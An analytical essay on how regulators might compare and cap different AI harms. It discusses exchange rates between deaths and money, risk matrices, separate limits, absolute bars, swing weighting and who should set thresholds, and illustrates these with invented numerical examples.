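A single decision sets only an upper or lower limit on how much a decision-maker values preventing a harm. Suppose a ministry pays $30 million for a safeguard that prevents two expected deaths. This implies that it values preventing a death at $15 million or more. If it then turns down a $200 million safeguard that would prevent four deaths, it values preventing a death at no more than $50 million. Together, the two decisions are consistent with any value from $15 million to $50 million.

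If the same ministry then spends $90 million to prevent one death in an air crash, no single value per death can explain all three of its decisions. Perhaps the ministry made a mistake, feared bad publicity, or thought that passengers had a special claim to protection. Even the first two decisions give a range for that value only if we assume the ministry cared about nothing except money and the number of deaths.

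Payments don't always imply equivalence either. Radin (1993) distinguishes two ideas of compensation, one that treats harm and dollars as commensurable and one that doesn't but still allows that a payment can be appropriate. A court that awards $200,000 for the loss of an eye need not believe that the eye was worth $200,000. Sunstein gives an example from private life, in which someone who cancels lunch with a friend could not properly offer $20 to make up for it.

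The reply is much stronger when a regulator writes a rule for many cases, such as a limit on total harm or a severity table, because the rule applies its exchange rates repeatedly. The rates implied by the 2026 expert survey's top class and by OpenAI's definition of severe harm differ by a factor of 1,000, and writing them down would probably have led someone to question them. If a regulator's considered judgements support only a range, though, publishing the range is more honest than publishing its midpoint.

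### The cost of refusing to compare

People who refuse to compare harms can end up protecting people less well. Herlitz calls one version of this problem value leakage. Suppose two agencies can each fund one programme. The first can protect 300,000 votes or prevent 200 deaths, and the second can protect another 300,000 votes or prevent 201 deaths. Neither agency can rank its options, so either choice seems reasonable. If the first prevents the 200 deaths and the second protects the votes, one more person dies than if they had made the opposite choices, and no more votes are protected.

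If they had swapped, they would have protected just as many votes and prevented 201 deaths. One person dies unnecessarily, although neither agency did anything it could recognise as a mistake. With a thousand such pairs of agencies, a thousand people would die unnecessarily. The agencies could avoid this by planning together or by using the same exchange rate. At 1,000 votes per death, for example, both would protect the votes, and at 2,000 votes per death both would prevent deaths. Either way, their choices would be consistent, and no alternative would have been better on both counts.

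This is a good argument for a shared rule, but it doesn't show that the rule's exchange rate is correct, since even an unreasonable rate would prevent this kind of waste. Herlitz considers both options unsatisfactory because separate measures allow leakage and a single number misdescribes what it measures. For AI, leakage may be the smaller problem if one body makes most of the decisions and can look at them together. It becomes serious if dozens of companies and national regulators each follow their own judgement.

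### A procedure instead of a theory of value

One can also use a common metric without believing that it measures what harms are worth. In *Incommensurability and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Adler (1998) concedes that adding up money values is a poor test of what is morally right. Adler imagines a device whose emissions redden the sunset for rich people watching from far away and cause lung trouble for poor people living nearby. The rich would pay a lot for this trivial pleasure, while the poor would accept a modest sum as compensation, so the device passes a cost-benefit test even though it makes people worse off overall.

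Adler defends cost-benefit analysis only as a procedure for making decisions. Officials have limited knowledge and may pursue aims of their own, so a rule that outsiders can check may lead to better results than asking officials to do whatever is best. Money is a convenient unit because people can use it for almost anything and many goods already have prices. According to Huang, who commented on the article, Adler found that incommensurability doesn't prevent this use of money, though one psychological claim, related to treating things as commodities, might.

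This defence works best where a given sum of money matters about as much to the people who gain as to those who lose. That is doubtful when an AI company's shareholders are much richer than the people its system endangers. Being right on average is also a weak defence of a procedure if one of its errors is an irreversible catastrophe.

Sunstein's break-even analysis requires less information than Adler's procedure because it needs only a bound on what an election is worth. It gives an answer unless the break-even point falls inside the range of reasonable values, which is also the case where the small-improvement argument applies.

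### What legal scholars say about AI and rights

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using high-risk AI systems. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, argues that the assessment's purpose is to avoid prejudice to rights and that cost-effectiveness is not a criterion. An employer couldn't defend a discriminatory hiring system by showing how much money it saved. Mantelero still calls for assessors to quantify the risks. An assessor could score severity and probability separately for each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, producing one figure for privacy and another for equality without converting them to a common scale.

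The severity of harm to a right still needs a definition. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, note that "risk to fundamental rights", "harm to fundamental rights" and "non-material damages" all refer to similar concepts. The chapter *Fundamental rights impact assessment* is more sceptical of standard scores, because whether someone has violated a right always depends on the context. It concludes that software can't automate compliance and that each use of an AI system needs its own examination. This is a reason not to give every privacy breach the same fixed value, but it leaves room for careful comparison, since the chapter also accepts that assessments can follow a systematic approach and provide similar information.

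Kaminski (2022), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, goes further and asks whether risk regulation is the right approach to AI at all. She argues that some difficulties come from the nature of risk regulation itself, including contested and non-quantifiable harms and the lack of ways for the public to take part. So she doubts whether at least some harms can be quantified, as well as whether they can be aggregated. She thinks regulators should consider other tools, including conditional licences, liability and rules about how companies design their systems.

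None of these positions requires harms to be incomparable in Raz's sense. A lawyer can think that a stolen election is plainly worse than a $1 million theft and still deny that a company may offset one against the other. Kaminski's alternatives still involve some comparison. An official who grants an AI company a conditional licence must decide which conditions are strict enough, and a court that holds the company liable for taking part in voter suppression must decide how much it should pay.

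## How much does the choice of metric change the verdict?

Even people who think some harms have no correct exchange rate may have to use one, so it helps to know how much depends on it. Suppose analysts expect an invented AI system to cause four harms each year:

- A: $2 billion in losses from cyberattacks
- B: 60 deaths
- C: a blackout that costs 4 million person-days of electricity supply and kills 10 people
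- D: a 10% chance of a class A5 loss of public confidence on the Swiss scale

For simplicity, this comparison assumes that one franc equals one dollar and that A, B and C are the same size every year. At Swiss prices, a death costs $7.4 million, a day without electricity $50 per person, and a class A5 loss of confidence $2.7 billion. The table changes only the price of a death. Scores are in millions of dollars, except in the column that counts only deaths.

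| Harm | Deaths alone | $0.1 million per death | Swiss price, $7.4 million | $10 million per death | $20 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B | 60 | 6 | 444 | 600 | 1,200 |
| C | 10 | 201 | 274 | 300 | 400 |
| D | 0 | 270 | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Ranking, worst first | B, C, then A and D tied | A, D, C, B | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
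| Over $1 billion | – | A | A | A | A, B |
| Over 50 deaths or the equivalent | B | A, B, C, D | A, B | A, B | A, B |

The 2026 expert survey's top class implies the lowest of these prices, and California's law implies the highest. At $0.1 million per death, B is the least bad harm. It becomes worse than C at $4 million, D at $4.5 million and A at about $33 million, and it is the worst if only deaths count. The ranking stays the same between $7.4 million and $20 million, although the price nearly triples.

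In this range, the dollar value placed on a death affects the verdict on B more than it affects B's rank, because B crosses the $1 billion limit at about $16.7 million per death.

Raising the price of a death makes B and C more likely to exceed the dollar limit, but it makes A, C and D less likely to exceed the limit in deaths, because each dollar lost then equals a smaller fraction of a death. At $0.1 million per death, A counts as 20,000 deaths. The two limits are equally strict only at $20 million per death, where 50 deaths equal $1 billion.

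The other prices also affect the verdict. If the blackout stopped the water pumps too, the same people would lose drinking water, which has a Swiss price of $500 per person-day. C would then rise from $274 million to about $2.3 billion and become the worst harm. For D, the verdict depends on how the analyst converts the harm to deaths. The Swiss scale treats a class A5 loss of confidence as equal to about 550 deaths, so a 10% chance of one counts as 55 deaths, which exceeds the limit of 50. Dividing D's $270 million by the full Swiss price of a death gives 36 deaths, which is within the limit.

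### If the victims were younger or older

In DALYs, the severity of B depends on the ages of its 60 victims. If all of them were 20, with 72 years left, B would cause 4,320 DALYs. If all were 80, with 14 years left, it would cause 840. At $250,000 per year of life (a $10 million value of a statistical life spread over 40 years), B costs $1.08 billion for the younger victims, which is over the limit, and $210 million for the older ones, which makes it the smallest of the four harms. (This assumes that the people who die in the blackout have an average of 40 years left.)

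B exceeds $1 billion only if its victims lose more than about 67 years on average. But measured only in DALYs, B would be worse than C even if all of B's victims were 80 and all of C's were 20, at 840 DALYs to 720. A and D would score zero DALYs unless they made people ill or killed them.

### Why the highest class and the sum disagree

The highest-class rule gives each harm the class of its worst consequence. On the Swiss scale, harm A is in class A5, and D would be too if it happened. B is in A3. C is also in A3 because of the lost electricity, though its deaths alone would put it in A1. D therefore ties with A as the worst harm, although it is the smallest when analysts compare expected harm at Swiss prices. The class reflects how bad the loss of confidence would be, but not the 90% chance that it won't happen.

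Grading the expected harm instead would put D's $270 million in A3. D would then tie with B and C, even though B costs over 60% more than C or D at Swiss prices.

The rules also give different results for the system as a whole. At Swiss prices, the four harms add up to about $3 billion, and the highest class is A5. If the developer eliminated B, C and D, the sum would fall by a third, but the highest class would still be A5. If deaths under B rose from 60 to 1,000, the sum would rise by about $7 billion, and the highest class would again stay the same.

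If the regulator uses the sum, a developer could cut cyber losses by $444 million, let deaths double from 60 to 120, and end up with the same total. Under the highest-class rule, the developer would get no credit for that cut, because A would still be in A5.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined grids that assign a risk level to each combination of severity and frequency grades. Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating.

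The most frequent Swiss likelihood class, for example, covers everything that happens at least once in 30 years, so it includes both a loss that occurs every year and one with a 10% chance each year. If only the classes were used, A and D would share a cell, although A's expected harm is more than seven times as large. The Federal Office for Civil Protection reduces this problem by plotting estimated values on its risk diagram and using class averages only where it has no specific estimate.

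A matrix can also reverse a ranking, as with the two fuel leaks. In another of Cox's examples, which Vatanpour and colleagues explain, a grid has two levels of severity and two of frequency, and more severe hazards are less frequent:

frequency = z − severity

Suppose z is 0.75, both scales run from 0 to 1, and "high" starts at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65 and a risk of 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. The matrix rates it medium because its frequency is high. A hazard with severity 0.35 has a frequency of 0.40 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because neither score reaches 0.5. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so ranking them at random would be better. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because risk managers have already made many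 severe events rare.

Cox's third complaint is that the inputs are ambiguous, because nobody can grade an uncertain consequence objectively and two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Krisper describes a similar problem in car safety. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where six times a year belongs. In a borderline case, choosing the lower exposure level can reduce the required safety level from D to C and halve the development work.

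Better labels can't remove all of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that combinations of severity and probability with equal risk form a curve, while the cells of a matrix have straight edges. Some cells must therefore mix higher and lower risks. Cox set three modest requirements:

- Every risk in a red cell must be greater than every risk in a green one.
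- A small increase in severity and probability must not turn a green rating red without passing through yellow.
- Equal risks should get the same colour as far as possible, at least at the extremes.

The only colouring of a three-by-three grid that meets these conditions has a green bottom row and left column, a red top right cell, and yellow everywhere else. Any hazard in the lowest probability row is therefore green, however severe. That would be a serious flaw in a matrix for AI catastrophes unless it had separate rows for very small probabilities.

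### Replies from people who use matrices

Some defenders of risk matrices have tested Cox's claims. In the blood-infection data that Vatanpour and colleagues used, frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about, yet a reversed ranking appeared only after they added generated hazards. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low.

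This is weak evidence that the worst errors are less common than Cox's example suggests, since the data contained no high risks, probably because blood services had already reduced them. Vatanpour and colleagues mainly defend matrices as a way to get staff talking about what could go wrong. That is a good reason to use one in a workshop, but not enough reason for a regulator to use one to check a limit.

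In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) accept much of the criticism and redesign the matrix for weather warnings. They start with a problem caused by severity categories that don't overlap. Suppose a warning requires at least a 10% chance of rain in any one category. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain triggers no warning, while one with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of severe or extreme rain does. Yet the chance of at least moderate rain is 27% in the first forecast and 11% in the second.

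They solve this by defining the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". Forecasters estimate the chance of each and issue the highest warning that results. Analysts could treat D the same way, by estimating the chance of a loss of confidence at class A4 or above, at A5 or above, and at A6 or above.

The redesign still needs exchange rates between different harms. In one of Taggart and Wilke's examples, hailstones 20 mm across and gusts of 25 metres per second both count as moderate. Someone has to decide that these are equally serious, just as someone has to decide what financial loss is as serious as a given number of deaths.

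Even a well-built matrix helps only if readers understand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices were not always better than plain text. Readers understood matrices better when scales with unequal steps had labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. This change is easy to make, but it doesn't make the ratings themselves more accurate.

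### Which disagreements could data settle?

The Swiss office separates uncertainty in its data from uncertainty in its model, which includes the prices. It says the prices reflect society's preferences and can have a crucial effect on the total. If two analysts with the same perfect forecast would still disagree, their dispute is about values.

| Question | Could data settle it? | Effect on the example |
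|---|---|---|
| How much cybercrime does the system add? | Yes, in principle | A could be $0.4 billion or $4 billion |
| Would the water pumps fail? | Yes | C rises from $274 million to about $2.3 billion |
| How serious would the loss of confidence be? | Partly | D is $87 million in class A4 and $870 million in A6 |
| Should a young person's death count for more? | No | B's cost depends on the victims' ages, or stays the same at any age |
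| How many dollars equal a death? | Partly | B ranges from $6 million to $1.2 billion |
| Should large events get extra weight? | No | D could become the worst harm |

The range for A assumes that its estimate is as uncertain as the one by Anterola and colleagues, which ran from one fifth of its central value to twice it. At $0.4 billion, A would be within the limit and rank below B at Swiss prices. Better data could therefore change the verdict on A, even though no price per death can.

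Setting a dollar value on a death is partly an empirical question and partly a value judgment. Surveys and wage data can show what people pay for safety, but not whether a regulator should use that figure or whether it should vary with income.

Whether to give large events extra weight is a separate choice from how to price harms. A 10% chance of losing $2.7 billion and a certain loss of $270 million have the same expected harm, but many people would worry more about the first. In an earlier analysis, the Federal Office for Civil Protection multiplied priced risks by 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100, depending on the class of event. If D got a factor of 10 and the other harms a factor of 1, D would rise from $270 million to $2.7 billion and move from last place to first, ahead of A, with no change in the forecasts or prices.

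### Reporting a verdict over a range

An analyst can report the exchange rate at which each verdict changes, instead of choosing one rate, so that readers can compare it with the values they find reasonable. A exceeds the $1 billion limit at any price per death, B exceeds it only above about $16.7 million per death, and C only above $80 million. D exceeds it only if a class A5 loss of confidence is worth more than $10 billion. B is within the limit at the OECD's world average of $2.7 million per death, at the Swiss price and at the US value of $14.2 million, but exceeds it at California's implied $20 million.

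The verdict on a total may depend on two uncertain prices. Suppose the developer eliminates A, and the regulator applies the $1 billion limit to B, C and D together. The table gives their total in millions of dollars.

| Class of the loss of confidence | $2.7 million per death | $7.4 million per death | $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | 476, within | 805, within | 1,281, over |
| A5 | 659, within | 988, within | 1,464, over |
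| A6 | 1,259, over | 1,588, over | 2,064, over |

At the Swiss price and class A5, the system passes by only $12 million, and it fails above about $7.6 million per death. Reporting this result alone would hide how close it is. With class A4, the verdict changes at $10.2 million per death, and with A6, the system fails at any price.

The regulator should choose the range before seeing the results, or a company could argue for whichever values let its system pass. The range also has to exclude values that few people would defend. The rates implied by the AI tables and OpenAI's definition span $0.1 million to $100 million per death, and if the range were that wide, the verdicts on B and C would both be undecided.

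## How can a limit be written without a single scale?

A regulator who can't settle on one exchange rate between harms can still write a limit on AI risk. The regulator can set a separate limit for each harm, list events any one of which triggers a response, forbid some outcomes outright, or act only where every exchange rate in a range leads to the same decision. The regulator can also have a panel choose the weights, which produces a single score but makes clear whose judgement it rests on.

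### Separate limits, as for rocket launches

The US rule for commercial space launches, 14 CFR 450.101, sets different limits for different people and things. Its online text, the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, lists these limits for each launch.

| Who or what the limit protects | Measure | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 1 in 10,000 |
| Workers at neighbouring launch operations, as a group | Expected casualties | 2 in 10,000 |
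| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in a million |
| Any one neighbouring worker | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aircraft | Probability of a hit by dangerous debris | 1 in a million |
| Critical assets | Probability of losing their function | 1 in 1,000 |
| Critical payloads | Probability of losing their function | 1 in 10,000 |

An operator has to meet every limit, so a very low risk to aircraft doesn't make up for a high risk to people on the ground, and nobody has to decide how many satellites equal a life. If all the limits were equally strict, losing a critical asset would count as a tenth of a casualty, which seems low for something that national security may depend on. The limits probably reflect what operators can achieve as well as how bad each loss would be.

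The regulation also covers unlikely but severe accidents. An operator can comply by showing that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. (The alternatives are a system for aborting the flight or a strong enough reliability record.) A limit on AI risk could similarly cap severity, whatever the probability.

The main weakness of separate limits is that they don't account for the total risk across hazards. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Under the old limits, a launch with a risk of 29 in a million from each hazard passed, despite a total of 87 in a million, while a launch with 31 in a million from debris alone needed a waiver. The merged limit still doesn't cover critical assets.

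An AI regulator would face a larger version of the problem. Suppose there are ten kinds of catastrophe, and the limit for each is a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. A system with a probability of 0.9 in 1,000 for every kind passes, although its chance of causing at least one catastrophe is about 0.9% a year if the risks are independent. Another system has a probability of 1.1 in 1,000 for one kind and zero for the rest, so it fails even though its total risk is about an eighth of the first system's.

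The regulator could add a cap on the probability of at least one catastrophe on the list, say 3 in 1,000. This needs no exchange rates, but it treats every catastrophe as equally bad. It also requires analysts to know how much the risks overlap. If all ten harms would come from the same event, the first system's total risk is only 0.09%.

Risk also accumulates across systems. The launch limits apply per launch, so the yearly risk to the public grows with the number of launches. A limit for each AI model would work the same way. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion is about what each company does.

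### Any one trigger is enough

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a list of triggers. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a set of draft guidelines, quotes it. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
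- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Any one of the harms on the list is enough to create a duty to report the incident, so nobody has to compare a death with a breach of rights. The list works fairly well for this purpose because little is lost if a company reports something that turns out to be minor.

The same list would be a poor test for banning a system. Suppose an AI system has 100 million users, and each has a 1-in-10-million chance of dying because of it each year. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. A ban on any system likely to cause a death would cover this one even if it saved 1,000 lives a year. The list also treats one death and 10,000 deaths alike.

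The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of terms that the Act leaves vague or undefined. Read literally, "irreversible" excludes a three-day blackout that engineers fully repair, although any deaths during the blackout would still count. The rights trigger doesn't include the word "serious", so a small breach might qualify. Numbers would make the triggers clearer, but they would bring back implied exchange rates, as California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion do.

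The Act's reporting deadlines suggest a ranking of harms, even though the Act doesn't put numbers on them. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* says the deadlines must take account of severity. Standard Intelligence gives them as two days for serious infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach of rights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The short deadline for infrastructure may reflect how quickly such failures can spread, rather than a judgement that a power failure is worse than a death. Still, a regulator who avoids ranking harms in a definition may have to rank them when deciding how to respond.

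### Absolute bars

Some harms seem so bad that no benefit could justify them. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that the probability of the most severe AI harms must be zero, and that regulators should require proof of safety against them.

A literal requirement of zero probability forbids everything. Suppose a regulator bars any AI system that could contribute to a pandemic. A reckless developer's model has a 1-in-100 chance of doing so each year, and a careful developer's has a 1-in-10-million chance. An email filter has a 1-in-a-trillion chance, because it might hide a doctor's warning about an outbreak. The rule bars all three systems. The careful developer gets no credit for a risk 100,000 times smaller than the reckless one's, so the rule gives neither developer a reason to improve.

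Testing can't show that a probability is zero either. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After a million tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. If people used the system a billion times a year, it could fail about 3,000 times.

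Touzet and colleagues accept that nobody can currently prove an advanced AI system safe. These systems have too many possible behaviours to list, they can find ways around rules, and developers can't directly test for some catastrophes, such as loss of control. Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI designs whose safety developers could prove. Until such designs exist, requiring zero probability amounts to banning advanced AI. Some people would welcome a ban, but proposing one openly would be more honest than requiring zero probability.

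Other industries do have absolute requirements that engineers can meet. An aircraft must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. A nuclear operator must show that the reactor core would survive a sudden loss of coolant even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. Accidents can still happen under these rules, but each rule requires the design to withstand a particular event, and engineers can check that without estimating the event's probability.

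The nearest equivalent for AI is a red line, which *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Three respondents to the paper's public consultation suggested self-replication as a red line. Evaluators can test for such a capability before release, but a negative result may only mean that they missed it.

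As with rights, a workable bar needs a maximum probability above zero. For example, the rule might reject any system with more than a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a pandemic, however many lives it would otherwise save. Risks below that level would go through the ordinary assessment. The cutoff would need to cover related models together, since 1,000 models that each pass with a yearly risk of 0.9 in a million have a combined risk of about 0.09% a year.

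### A range of exchange rates

If reasonable people disagree about an exchange rate, a regulator can test a system at every rate in an agreed range and act only if they all give the same verdict. Suppose the limit is $1 billion a year and the agreed value of a death ranges from $2.7 million, the OECD's world average, to $14.2 million, the official US value.

| Expected yearly harm | Total at $2.7 million per death | Total at $14.2 million per death | Verdict |
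|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million and 30 deaths | $481 million | $826 million | Within the limit |
| $400 million and 50 deaths | $535 million | $1.11 billion | Undecided |
| $900 million and 60 deaths | $1.06 billion | $1.75 billion | Over the limit |

The method settles two of the three cases without anyone choosing a single rate from the range. But the developer of the undecided system still needs to know whether they can release it. If the regulator applies one default to every undecided system, the range becomes a single rate again. Blocking them all has the same result as always using $14.2 million per death, and allowing them all has the same result as always using $2.7 million.

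The range matters only if undecided cases get different treatment, such as a public hearing, a limited release or a demand for more safeguards. Treating them differently is manageable only if the range is narrow enough to leave few cases undecided.

The closest established method is robust decision making, which analysts use for climate and disaster risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as testing each option across many plausible futures against several measures of success. These futures usually differ in facts, such as how much the sea rises, whereas a range of exchange rates covers differences in values. Analysts could vary the facts and the exchange rates at once. Ziosi and colleagues say the suitability of such methods for frontier AI is largely untested.

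### Weights from a panel

Swing weighting lets a group choose exchange rates without naming a price for anything. The organisers first set a best and a worst level for each harm. They then ask panel members to imagine that every harm is at its worst level and to say which one they would most want to move to its best level. That change, or "swing", gets 100 points, and members score the other swings relative to it.

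Suppose a panel gives these scores:

| Harm | Worst level in a year | Best level | Points for the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Voters wrongly removed from the roll | 300,000 | 0 | 60 |
| Financial loss | $2 billion | 0 | 40 |

If harm is proportional to the numbers, each death counts as one point, as does every 5,000 lost votes or $50 million in losses. A system expected to cause 30 deaths, 50,000 lost votes and $1 billion in losses scores 30 + 10 + 20 = 60 points. The regulator can compare this score with a limit in points.

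The weights are meaningful only with the levels they were set for. If the worst financial loss were $10 billion instead of $2 billion, its swing should get 200 points instead of 40 to keep the same exchange rate. A panel that thought "money matters less than votes" and gave it 40 points again would raise the implied price of a death from $50 million to $250 million without noticing. Panels could realistically make this mistake, since respondents in the British safety surveys paid little attention to the size of the risk reduction. Organisers can make it less likely by showing members the exchange rates their scores imply and letting them revise.

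An average can also hide disagreement within the panel. If half the panel gave the financial swing 10 points and the other half gave it 70, the mean would be 40. One half would value a death at $200 million and the other at about $29 million, and the $50 million implied by the mean would reflect neither view. The regulator could instead keep each member's set of weights separate and act when, say, 90% of the sets lead to the same verdict. Requiring everyone to agree would let one member with unusual views block any decision.

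In 2010 a committee of British drug experts used swing weighting to compare 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful overall, although heroin, crack and methamphetamine did the most harm to users themselves, so alcohol's rank depended on how much weight the experts gave to harm to other people. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues list multi-criteria decision analysis, which includes swing weighting, among the tools for choosing between options. They also cite work on combining AI risks in a weighted sum, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

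### Who should choose the limits and weights?

Few experts think companies should set risk thresholds alone. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that only companies should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. The statement that only governments should set them averaged −0.42. Most respondents preferred that several groups set them together. They also tended to reject a single threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67), but some may have done so because they wanted more levels of risk rather than a separate limit for each harm.

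The experts worried most about conflicts of interest, and their ratings of the statement that these can influence the process averaged 1.54. A company that sets its own exchange rate can choose one that lets its model pass. There is also little evidence that companies involve the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer 0% on this point because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

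In other dangerous industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet the standard, according to Behrens and Özcan's review of nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. Limits can differ between countries. The US limit on the yearly probability of core damage in a reactor is 1 in 10,000, while the French limit is 1 in 100,000. Such differences, like those between national prices for a death, are harder to justify for AI because its harm can cross borders.

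Government rules are open to public comment, but companies are the most likely to respond. When the FAA proposed its single launch limit, it received comments from seven companies, including SpaceX, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, and only two individuals. The FAA still refused Orbital Sciences' request for a looser limit on the risk to any one person, because it saw too little evidence to justify the change. But nobody in that process represented the people living under the flight path as a group.

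*Risk Tiers* is a June 2025 report by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It concludes that public deliberation and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, and suggests surveys of affected people as a starting point. Participants agreed that the current division of work between companies, governments and outside evaluators was probably not the best, but they did not settle on a replacement. They also thought some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, may be impossible to model with numbers. For those, Caputo and colleagues propose ranking written scenarios by how fully the harm occurs.

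The meeting did not set any exchange rates between harms, but its illustration implies one. In the illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm are both unacceptable. If the two limits are equally strict in terms of expected harm, a serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as a minor one. An official who used such a table to set actual limits would be making that judgement for everyone.

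There is little evidence of what the public thinks. The consultation that accompanied the expert survey was advertised by email and on LinkedIn and drew 45 people, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey of 960 people in the United States. The survey covered which failures and risks they knew about and who should deal with them, but not how they would trade one harm against another. Surveys of how people weigh different AI harms are hard to find, although the research on elections and income shows that such questions can work.

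Expertise in AI cannot replace such evidence. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts who qualified through professional experience or publications on AI and its risks. That background helps them estimate how likely an attack is, but it gives them no special authority on how many lost votes are as bad as a death.

These choices could sensibly go to different bodies. A legislature could decide which harms no benefit may outweigh, since voters can replace its members. A randomly selected citizens' panel could weight the remaining harms, and a regulator could turn those weights into limits and update them as prices and evidence change. Companies would estimate the risks of their own systems, and outside auditors would check the figures.

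A citizens' panel would still need time to learn what the choices mean, and its members would come from one country. If a French panel set the weights for a model that people use in Nigeria, Nigerians would bear some of the risk without having a say. An international panel could include them, but its weights would not be binding until governments adopted them.
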